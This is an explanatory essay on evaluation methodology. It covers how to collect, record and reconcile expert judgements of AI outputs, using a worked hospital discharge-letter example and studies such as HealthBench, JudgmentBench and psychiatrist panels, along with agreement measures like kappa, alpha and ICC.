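Suppose a hospital asks its physicians to grade 100 discharge letters drafted by an AI system as pass or fail. Letter 37 sends a patient home on a Friday with six more days of an antibiotic that a nurse has to give intravenously once a day. The drug and dose are right, but one physician fails the letter because the district's community nurses don't give intravenous drugs at weekends, so the patient would miss two doses.

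The hospital could have asked the same physician for a mark out of ten, a choice between two drafts, a list of criteria met or not met, underlined errors or a written comment. Each form records a different part of the physician's opinion, and most would leave out the part about the nurses. Practice varies. In 284 computational linguistics papers in which people had judged longer AI-written texts, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026, *Illusions of the Gold Standard*) found yes-or-no judgements in 26%, pairwise comparisons in 22%, scales of agreement in 22% and numerical scores in 21%.

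### Scores and pass-or-fail verdicts

A numerical score records how good the expert thinks the output is, and scores are easy to average over hundreds of outputs. But a score doesn't show why the expert gave it or how strict the expert is.

For *CQA-Eval* (2025), Bologna, Pan and colleagues hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to patients' questions, some by doctors and some by AI models. The physicians rated correctness, relevance and the mention of risks on a five-step scale from "disagree" to "agree". Rating a whole answer took about four minutes on average. Before measuring agreement, the researchers merged the five steps into three because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation but no useful information. A short scale with a label on every step is probably enough for most expert work.

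A pass-or-fail scale suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a letter may go out. But it counts a letter that barely passes the same as an excellent one, so an evaluator who wants to track gradual improvement between versions needs a finer scale.

### Pairwise comparison

GDPval used pairwise comparison, which builds on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 observation that people tell two things apart more reliably than they rate one thing alone. Comparing also lets the expert weigh qualities that are hard to name, such as how persuasive a brief is. But the result doesn't show whether either output is good enough to use. If both drafts of letter 37 prescribe the same antibiotic, the physician can't object to it by choosing between them.

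Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried comparisons and rubrics on the same material with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write drafts that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and analytical depth. On one task a lawyer compared three drafts in pairs, and on the next scored three drafts against a rubric that other legal experts had written.

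When the lawyers compared two drafts, they preferred the one that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores put two drafts in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method, and the gap widened when the researchers pooled their verdicts. The pooled ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rubrics (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric score.

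The time saving will not carry over to every task. Each lawyer compared three pairs made from the same three drafts, so the third comparison required no new reading. GDPval's comparisons involved long files and took over an hour each.

The accuracy also needs a caveat, because the drafts meant to be better were longer. Yang and colleagues ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which draft was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better draft was associated with its length. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a memo may be longer because it covers more. The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to the differences the researchers created by prompting, since both drafts earned the same points in about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. I think comparisons are a good choice for ranking systems quickly, but the experiment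 doesn't settle whether lawyers' rubrics measure quality badly in general.

### Criteria, marked errors and comments

A rubric lists the reasons for a verdict before anyone grades. Each criterion is either met or not met, so a second expert can check the grading line by line, and an automated grader can attempt it. The list omits whatever its author didn't foresee. Hardly anyone writing general criteria for discharge letters, for example, would think of the nurses' weekend rota in one district. Rubrics also take a long time to write. In Zheng, Li and colleagues' *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, writing a case took 8 to 16 physician-hours and independent review took another 2 to 4. Spending that time makes sense when many systems will attempt the same task, or when the evaluator has to explain where a system falls short.

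Marking errors in the text shows a developer what to fix. Bologna and colleagues also had their physicians judge up to six sentences per answer one at a time. This took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for judging the answer as a whole. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, perhaps because a sentence's relevance depends on the answer around it. Judging only three sentences per answer gave similar ratings for about half the effort.

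Rating individual sentences also seems to have removed a penalty for short answers. The doctors' answers, which were shorter than the models', scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when the physicians rated them whole and 0.99 when they rated them sentence by sentence.

Experts who underline errors freely may underline different ones. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compares two people's marks using F1, a measure that is 1 when all their marks coincide. F1 was between 0.28 and 0.34 when any overlap counted, and between 0.11 and 0.20 when the two also had to name the same type of error. Omissions are also a problem because they leave nothing to underline. In letter 37, the line about the antibiotic is correct, but nobody has made arrangements for the weekend. Marking is most useful for wrong facts, doses, dates and citations.

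A free comment would let the physician record the point about the nurses even if nobody had anticipated it. But comments can't be averaged, and somebody has to read and sort them. Writing them may add little time, because an expert who has carefully compared two long texts has already worked out most of the reasons. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds to choose between two responses, and 455 seconds to choose and also mark what they liked and disliked. Marking passages is not the same as writing a sentence, but the 36-second difference is encouraging. The hospital in the example therefore asks for a pass or fail and a one-sentence comment, knowing that the stated reason may be incomplete.

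### How HealthBench turns physicians' opinions into points

HealthBench uses rubrics on a large scale. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI produced the 5,000 conversations partly by machine and partly by having people try to provoke bad answers. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for the AI system's next reply and gave each one between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for harmful or misleading behaviour, as in Scale AI's benchmark. There are 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

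To score a reply, a grader decides which criteria it meets, adds their points, and divides by the sum of the positive points available. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's joint bleed won't stop and that the patient's blood pressure is still dropping after treatment with clotting factor. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor but never tells the clinician to call for help.

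| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The points add up to −3 and the positive values to 25, so the score is −3/25 = −0.12. If the reply had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, the score would have been 17/25 = 0.68. If the same advice had come at the end, the score would have been 7/25 = 0.28. The weights record the clinical opinion that calling for help matters more than the rest in this situation, which a plain count of criteria would miss.

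Published accounts differ on how HealthBench handles negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any reply's negative score to zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official method lets a single conversation score below zero and limits only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. If two conversations score −0.12 and 0.60, the first rule gives an average of 0.30 and the second gives 0.24. Anyone comparing HealthBench figures from two companies should check which rule each used.

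*InclusionMed* (2026) describes the second rule for HealthBench Professional, a later test that also adjusts each score for response length before averaging. This is presumably because a long response has more chances to mention the things that earn points.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians set the weights without a transparent reason for putting one point above another, and without a formal link to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. An outsider can look up guidelines, but they can't supply a criterion about one district's nurses. An easier remedy is for the physician who sets a weight to write a sentence explaining why, with a guideline reference if there is one.

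### Writing criteria that other people can apply

The person who applies a criterion is usually not the one who wrote it, so the wording has to be clear without the writer's explanation. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, requires each criterion to be a complete sentence and discourages partial credit. It also gives rubric writers several AI-generated answers to each question so they can check whether their wording is clear. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has an AI model draft the criteria. Its instruction to name the actual value, as in "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL", would help human authors too, because a reply could mention creatinine and get the value wrong.

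The number of criteria also affects the result. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot, too few criteria missed the core of a case and too many drew attention to minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32, so the team settled on 30 equally weighted criteria. Physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians scored the answers, which met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria (34%).

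Eleven leading AI models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria in the same benchmark. An AI model graded their answers, whereas physicians graded the physicians' answers, so the scores don't show that the models are better than the physicians. They do show that a rubric written at leisure can ask for far more than a doctor would normally write in a reply. A model that meets half the criteria is therefore not half as good as a doctor, and an evaluator who wants to make that kind of comparison has to score some human answers against the same rubric.

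People other than experts are also worth asking for criteria. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), dietitians, mathematics teachers, people who had used such services and a language model wrote criteria for the same tasks. Each wrote a first list from the prompt alone and revised it after seeing three AI answers.

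The experts were the most specific. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. Others wanted the AI system to ask about the person's medication or weight-loss timeline before giving advice. Lay users asked for bullet points, diagrams, a plain-language summary and price comparisons. The model mostly restated the prompt in general terms, though only the model checked that an explanation suited the student's school year. The study is small and its models are two years old, so its findings about them may no longer hold. The difference between experts and lay users is easier to believe, since patients have to follow the advice and dietitians don't. The hospital should ask a few patients and a community nurse what they need from discharge letters.

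Writing criteria is also a skill that experts may lack. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve weeks spent with a university team building a chatbot for teachers. The teaching experts knew little about AI, struggled when asked to design evaluation criteria, and got tired of repetitive tasks. The team ended up writing the criteria with them, which seems better than asking experts to write criteria alone.

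### Running the session

Experts need to know what the output is for before they can judge it. In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen would miss the deadline. They disagree because nobody told them what to judge, and neither has made a mistake.

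Letter 37 raises the same problem. The patient notes that the AI system received may not have mentioned the nurses' rota. The letter should probably pass if the hospital wants to know how well the system used its information, but fail if the hospital wants to know whether the letter is safe to send. The hospital chooses to judge safety, so its instruction is to fail a letter if following it in this district would leave the patient untreated or at risk. Only about half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read include guidelines for the people judging. In *CQA-Eval*, the physicians kept written definitions with examples open while they worked, and after each batch they rated how easy the instructions were to follow.

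Practice on shared cases shows where the instructions are unclear. Mei and colleagues trained their five readers over three weeks. Each reader coded the same ten papers alone, discussed the differences one to one with the lead researchers, and then coded five more. The group reached 73% agreement. Most evaluators can't spare three weeks, but half a day on ten letters would reveal the question about the rota. The organiser should change the instructions where people read them differently, but should not talk a physician out of a well-founded objection just to raise the agreement figure. Practice letters shouldn't count towards the result, because the physicians have discussed them.

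The experts should not know which system produced an output. Removing names was not enough in GDPval's comparisons, because style could still reveal the author, but putting every output into the same template helps a little. In the discharge example, the physicians also know that all 100 letters come from an AI system. The hospital could mix in letters by its own junior doctors without saying which are which, and would then also learn how many human letters fail. But the organiser can hide too much. If the patient's district is removed along with the other identifying details, the physician can no longer see that the weekend is a problem.

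Showing outputs in random order keeps an expert's tiredness from always affecting the same ones. Bologna and colleagues shuffled the questions within each batch but kept the three answers to a question in the same batch, so that physicians didn't have to keep returning to old cases. They also alternated between the two ways of judging. Yang and colleagues gave each lawyer the tasks in a random order and let them skip tasks outside their field, but not methods. Otherwise, lawyers who disliked rubrics could have avoided them, which would have weakened the comparison between the methods.

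The repeat test for choosing experts is also useful during the session. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw some pairs of responses a second time, after a long delay and in reversed order, and no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. They also saw pairs of identical responses, which catch people who aren't reading. Bologna and colleagues repeated six answers per physician, too few to support a firm conclusion, since a single changed verdict lowers a physician's consistency from 100% to 83%. The hospital might repeat ten or fifteen letters if it has time. In Mei and colleagues' review, only 6% of the papers filter out careless judgements, and 22% describe any procedure for ensuring quality.

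A time limit prevents one difficult case from using up the budget, but a strict one may push experts to judge by whatever they can see fastest, such as length and layout. Yang and colleagues encouraged their lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, but did not require it. They logged 56 evaluations at over 30 minutes. The longest was 3,244 minutes, or more than two days, presumably because someone left a browser tab open. They excluded these records from the time calculation but kept the judgements, which is sensible because a break is not evidence of a poor judgement.

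### What an AI's suggestion does to a judge

Having graders check verdicts suggested by an AI system would seem to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York. One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either in a plain list, in a list that named AI as its source, or already highlighted on the screen.

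GPT-4's suggested labels didn't make workers faster. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt, and those who saw the suggestions took 66 to 79, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more confident. They also largely adopted the suggestions, even when told that AI had produced them. When at least three of five workers had to agree on a label, unaided groups confirmed 40% of GPT-4's labels, while groups that had seen the labels confirmed 81% to 87%.

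The same GPT-4 output had an F1 score of 0.47 when measured against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 when measured against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. The suggestions also changed the answers to the community's questions. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unaided labels, with 4 occurrences, but it occurred 19 times when workers saw the suggestions.

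Schroeder and colleagues tested crowdworkers on a task with no clear right answer, and they leave open whether experts would be better at resisting suggested labels. A physician checking a drug dose probably would be. I see little reason to expect the same when the question is whether a letter is clear enough for the family doctor. Agreement between physicians wouldn't reveal the problem, because the suggestions can themselves raise agreement. Agreement among all five crowdworkers on GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The safe procedure is for the physician to enter a verdict before seeing any automated warning. If the warning points to a real error that the physician missed, the physician can change the verdict, and the record keeps both verdicts.

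### The record of one judgement

HealthBench's published physician judgements are a useful starting point for deciding what to store. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyse 60,896 of them in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each record contains a criterion, a conversation, a reply, a physician's verdict of met or not met, and an anonymous number for the physician. These records can be used to count how often physicians disagreed about a reply, but they do not include reasons for the verdicts.

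The hospital's record of letter 37 needs to include more information, because the verdict depends on something that isn't in the letter. The entries below are part of the invented example.

| Field | Entry for letter 37 | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and qualification | Physician 07; general medicine; 11 years in this district; licence check on file | Was this person competent to judge, and how did they judge the other letters? |
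| Exact output and version | Full text of the letter; the notes the system received; model name and version; date | What did the physician see, and does the verdict apply to the system in use now? |
| Instructions | Version 2: fail a letter if following it in this district would leave the patient untreated or at risk | Did all the physicians answer the same question? |
| Verdict | Fail | How many letters passed, and did other physicians agree? |
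| Confidence | 4 out of 5 | Which verdicts should a second physician look at first? |
| Rationale | "Patient will miss the Saturday and Sunday doses, and the letter makes no other arrangement." | Does the fault lie in the medicine, the wording or the local arrangements? |
| Contextual fact relied on | Community nurses in this district do not give intravenous drugs at weekends | What would have to be true for the verdict to stand? |
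| Source of that fact | Phone call with the nursing team's coordinator in March; no document | Who could confirm it? |
| Time taken | 6 minutes; twelfth letter of the session | Did the physician have time to read the letter, and were they likely to be tired? |
| AI help | None | Can the verdict serve as an independent test of an automated grader? |
| Later changes | None | Is this the original verdict, and if not, who changed it and why? |

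Most of this takes no work from the physician, because the grading software can fill in the identifier, the text, the instructions and the time. It can also store the model's name without showing it. The physician enters the verdict, the confidence, a sentence of rationale, and the fact and its source, then ticks a box about AI help.

The contextual fact has its own field because a rationale usually mixes it with medical opinion. A physician has to judge whether two missed doses matter, but a clerk could find out whether the nurses work at weekends by phoning the nursing service. The physicians should fill in this field for letters that pass as well. Somebody may have passed letter 52 because they know that the local pharmacy delivers, and a hospital elsewhere that relied on that verdict would be misled.

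Experts' confidence ratings are a limited guide to how much they agree. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* reported almost the same confidence for whole answers as for single sentences (3.37 and 3.40 out of 5), although their agreement on correctness and relevance differed greatly between the two. Confidence ratings are still a reasonable way to decide which letters to reread first.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) offers a good model for recording later changes, although it applies the method to test questions and not to verdicts. It stores each edit to a task with the review comment that prompted it, the place in the file, the text before and after, and the reason, so that a physician can accept or reject each edit separately. The hospital can do the same for verdicts by adding a dated line and never overwriting the old one. If the nursing service started weekend rounds in the autumn, letter 37 would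 become safe to send, but the physician's fail from the spring would still have been correct at the time.

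## Measuring and interpreting disagreement between experts

Suppose the hospital asks a second physician to grade the same 100 discharge letters without seeing the first physician's verdicts. Physician A passes 82 letters and Physician B passes 78. Comparing their verdicts letter by letter shows more disagreement than these similar totals suggest.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
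| A passes | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| A fails | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The physicians give the same verdict on 80 letters and disagree on 20. The hospital needs to know whether that is a good level of agreement, and it needs a rule for deciding the 20 disputed letters.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which experts give the same verdict, here 0.80. Luck accounts for some of it, because both physicians pass most letters. If each handed out verdicts at random at their own pass rate, both would pass a letter 0.82 × 0.78 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.18 × 0.22 = 4% of the time. They would agree on 68% of letters without reading any. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the physicians cover:

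κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for anything worse. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more experts.

Kappa can be very low even when experts rarely disagree. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from peer reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. When two scientists judged the same human-written criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. They accepted most of the criticisms, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the same judgements. For the hospital's letters, AC1 would be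 0.71 against a kappa of 0.38. Reporting only one of these numbers can make the same experts look careful or careless, so an evaluator should include the full table of counts.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the hospital's case, that is 1 − 0.20/0.32, or 0.38 again. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of experts, with missing ratings and with rating scales, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 supports firm conclusions and 0.667 tentative ones. Few expert panels on open-ended work reach either level. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set those two thresholds in advance, and its experts reached alphas of 0.53 and 0.49.

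For numerical scores, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between raters + remaining variance)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation in scores reflects differences between the outputs, and the rest reflects differences between the people scoring them (the raters) and other noise. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this noise. If one rater has an ICC of r, the average of k raters has an ICC of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), by the Spearman–Brown formula. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.57 for one rater's overall score and up to 0.73 for the average of two, as the formula predicts.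 It therefore helps to check whether a paper's ICC is for one rater or for an average.

An ICC can also be low because the outputs are all about equally good. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 21 AI-written research analyses on a seven-point scale. Their overall ratings differed by only 0.67 points on average, but the ICC was −0.15. The two kinds of AI system under comparison differed by even less, 0.39 points, so the ratings could not show which was better. The audiologist study had only moderate agreement, but every rater scored the AI higher than the human audiologists, and the AI still scored higher when the researchers left out any one rater. Checking whether a result holds without any one rater is often more useful than the ICC.

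### Why agreement does not show correctness

Suppose Physician A knows about the nurses' weekend rota and Physician B, who moved to the district last month, does not. A fails letter 37 and B passes it, so it is one of the 20 letters on which they disagree. If the hospital had hired two newcomers, both would have passed the letter, which would have raised agreement but made the evaluation worse.

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes reliability (how consistent a measurement is) from validity (whether it measures the right thing). Even very high agreement between experts is evidence only of reliability. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three experts gave the same verdict at 26 of 30 checkpoints in data-analysis projects, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. The paper cautions that further evidence is needed to establish that the shared verdict follows the right methodological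 rule.

Experts who trained at the same school or read the same outdated guideline may share a mistake. An evaluator can check for shared mistakes by adding one or two judges from a different background, though agreement will probably fall.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, studied disagreement between experts in a field where a bad answer can lead to a death. They invented messages from users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user hints that the after-work routine has become more "elaborate", while another admits to drinking far more than before. Four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages.

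Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 replies without knowing which model had written them. They used a five-point scale for each of eight factors: severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical usefulness and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply explained the AI's limits. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

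The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Anything below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. On a five-point scale, their ratings of these replies differed from the panel's average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest. The 0.14-point gap is probably real, but it is small, and the psychiatrists also disagreed a good deal about the milder topics.

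Much of the disagreement was systematic. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203. A steady gap of this size is enough to push alpha below zero, even if A and C never ranked the replies in opposite orders.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave reasons for the gap. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was satisfied with its boundaries if it did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply could still fail. C thought about users from many cultures and circumstances, whom an AI cannot know, and so rated boundaries highly only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Jafari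 and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical outlooks that further training of the psychiatrists would not remove.

The interviews make this explanation convincing for boundaries, but the paper's printed scale also supports a simpler one. A 4 requires a "clear role statement", while a 2 is described as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither level. A and C may have handled this gap differently, and better wording could have removed part of their disagreement.

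C's harm ratings also fit poorly with Jafari and colleagues' description of C as the psychiatrist who saw the most potential harm. They based this on C's average harm ratings, which were the highest at 4.73 and 4.78, but a 5 on the printed scale means no foreseeable harm. If C used the scale as printed, C was the strictest of the three about quality and the least worried about harm. The panel also had only one person for each outlook, so nobody can tell how much the ratings reflect an outlook that other psychiatrists share and how much they reflect the individual.

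### Split verdicts in HealthBench

HealthBench's physicians gave verdicts of met or not met instead of scores. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged against one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

The HealthBench physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so two of them would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement works out at roughly 0.36, close to the hospital's 0.38. The nearest comparable figure for the psychiatrists is an alpha of 0.15 over all eight factors. The physicians agreed more than the psychiatrists, but both groups were far below 0.667.

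Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the verdicts by source. The identity of the physician explained 2.4%, and the criterion explained 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from sources they could not identify.

The 2.4% measures only leniency, meaning how far a verdict depends on whether a generally strict or a generally lenient physician gave it, not how much physicians disagree overall. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points between physicians' pass rates. This is an empirical estimate of s in the earlier panel-size formula, which gives a typical error of about three points for a panel of five. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians, the share of split cases changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

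The 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad replies, so it doesn't measure disagreement either. The split rate allows a rough correction. A verdict that is positive 77% of the time has a variance of 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. The variance between two physicians judging the same case is half the split rate, or about 0.11. So a little over three-fifths of the total variance is disagreement about the same case, and only a small part of that is leniency.

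Physicians had separately labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Those grading the replies disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where medicine itself has no clear answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty may add little disagreement because physicians can agree that a reply should admit it. But if nobody knows whether the patient is pregnant, one physician may assume that she isn't and another may fail the reply for not asking.

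The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, so most splits have some other cause. The comparison is also between different conversations, and their criteria may have differed too. Nothing else that Borgohain and Mariathas tried predicted splits well. A model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5.

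### Leniency, differences over cases and inconsistency

Two experts can disagree because one is stricter in general, because they see a particular case differently, or because one of them would have given a different verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas call these level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise, terms they take from *Noise*, a book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

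The hospital can use its table to compare how strict the two physicians are. Of the 20 letters they disagreed on, Physician A passed and Physician B failed 12, while B passed and A failed the other 8. B is slightly stricter overall, but strictness can't explain most of the disagreements, because if it were the only difference, B would have failed all 20.

The repeat test estimates how inconsistent each physician is. Suppose each physician reverses 12% of their own verdicts. Two physicians with identical opinions would then also split on about 12 letters in 100, because each is inconsistent. That would leave about eight of the 20 splits as real differences of opinion, although without the repeat test all 20 would look like them.

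Neither the psychiatrists nor the HealthBench physicians rated anything twice, and both papers list this as a limitation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The rate may be higher or lower for physicians judging the wording of an AI reply. Psychiatrist C's 332 scores of 2 on boundaries are too regular to come from inconsistency, but inconsistency may well explain part of the disagreement on the other factors.

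The remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. If some experts are consistently stricter than others and all of them rated the same items, the evaluator can easily correct for this by subtracting each rater's average. Collecting repeated or additional judgements reduces the effect of inconsistency. When experts disagree about particular cases, somebody has to read their rationales, because a correction formula cannot show whether one expert noticed something that the other missed.

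### Why the two studies differ

The rating scale is a likely reason why the psychiatrists differed greatly and consistently in strictness, while HealthBench's physicians differed only slightly. A psychiatrist rating a reply's empathy from 1 to 5 must decide how much empathy deserves a 4, and can apply that private standard to all 360 replies. A yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for private standards. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), pairs of insurance experts applied written rules to claims and agreed on about 91% of yes-or-no judgements, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.81. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts sorted medical research tools into quality ranks and chose the same rank only 37.3% of the time, although they were within one rank of each other 74.7% of the time.

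Part of this effect arises only because experts agree more often by chance when they have fewer options. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study agreed on 86% of judgements about whether a criticism was correct (yes or no) and 60% of judgements about its importance (three levels). Kappa was about the same for both, at 0.28 and 0.31. The insurance experts' high kappas probably came as much from the written rules as from the yes-or-no format.

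The number of raters also matters, because one person with unusual standards supplies a third of the data in a panel of three but hardly affects the result among 186 physicians. HealthBench's 2.4% was also calculated as if each physician were equally strict about everything, whereas psychiatrist C was strict about boundaries and mild about harm. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed physicians to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, this new component accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variance previously attributed to the criterion. So roughly 8% of the variance may reflect the kind of difference that separated the psychiatrists on boundaries, which is more than the 2.4% suggests but still much less than in the psychiatrists' panel.

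The evidence that the field explains the contrast is weaker. Psychiatrists disagree about diagnoses even when they see patients in person. In field trials of the American diagnostic manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28. But when Borgohain and Mariathas sorted the HealthBench conversations into 26 medical specialties, no two specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. The type of question within a field seems to matter more. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports that the averaged scores of five experts had an ICC of 0.94 for the Western diagnosis and 0.75 for instructions on taking the remedy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the ICCs for a single expert would be about 0.76 and 0.37.

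No study has varied the scale, the panel and the field separately. A simple experiment would be to ask the three psychiatrists, yes or no, whether each of the same replies tells the user that it comes from an AI. Psychiatrists A and C would probably agree almost every time. They would still disagree about whether a good reply has to do this, but they would argue about it once, when somebody writes the criteria, and it would no longer affect hundreds of scores. HealthBench's graders received criteria that others had chosen, so its low figure for leniency is weak evidence that physicians agree on what a good reply contains.

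Both studies also suggest that missing information causes disagreement. Psychiatrist B told the interviewers that rating a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and that another rater might imagine someone else. Some disagreements that look like differences in outlook may arise because the experts imagined different patients.

### Turning several judgements into one result

The simplest rule is a majority vote. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between the hospital's two physicians, and larger even-numbered panels can also tie. In *MA-Bench* (2026), four planning experts split two against two on 26 of 190 items. *MA-Bench* left those items out when it compared its automated judge with the experts, which makes the comparison easier because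 it removes the items the experts found hardest.

A majority can also outvote the only expert who knows the relevant fact. If the hospital adds a third physician who doesn't know the nurses' rota, letter 37 passes by two votes to one.

Adjudication might lead to the right verdict on letter 37. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts label each source independently and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If the adjudicator reads Physician A's rationale and phones the nursing service, they will correctly fail the letter. An adjudicator who sees only "pass" and "fail" has to guess, and may side with the more senior colleague.

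Experts' agreement with an adjudicated reference can overstate their agreement with each other. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark on sports and health coaching, reports that individual experts matched the adjudicated reference between 80.6% and 86.0% of the time, and warns that this isn't agreement between experts. Two experts who each match the reference on 83% of yes-or-no criteria could agree with each other on as few as 66%, if they differ from the reference on different criteria.

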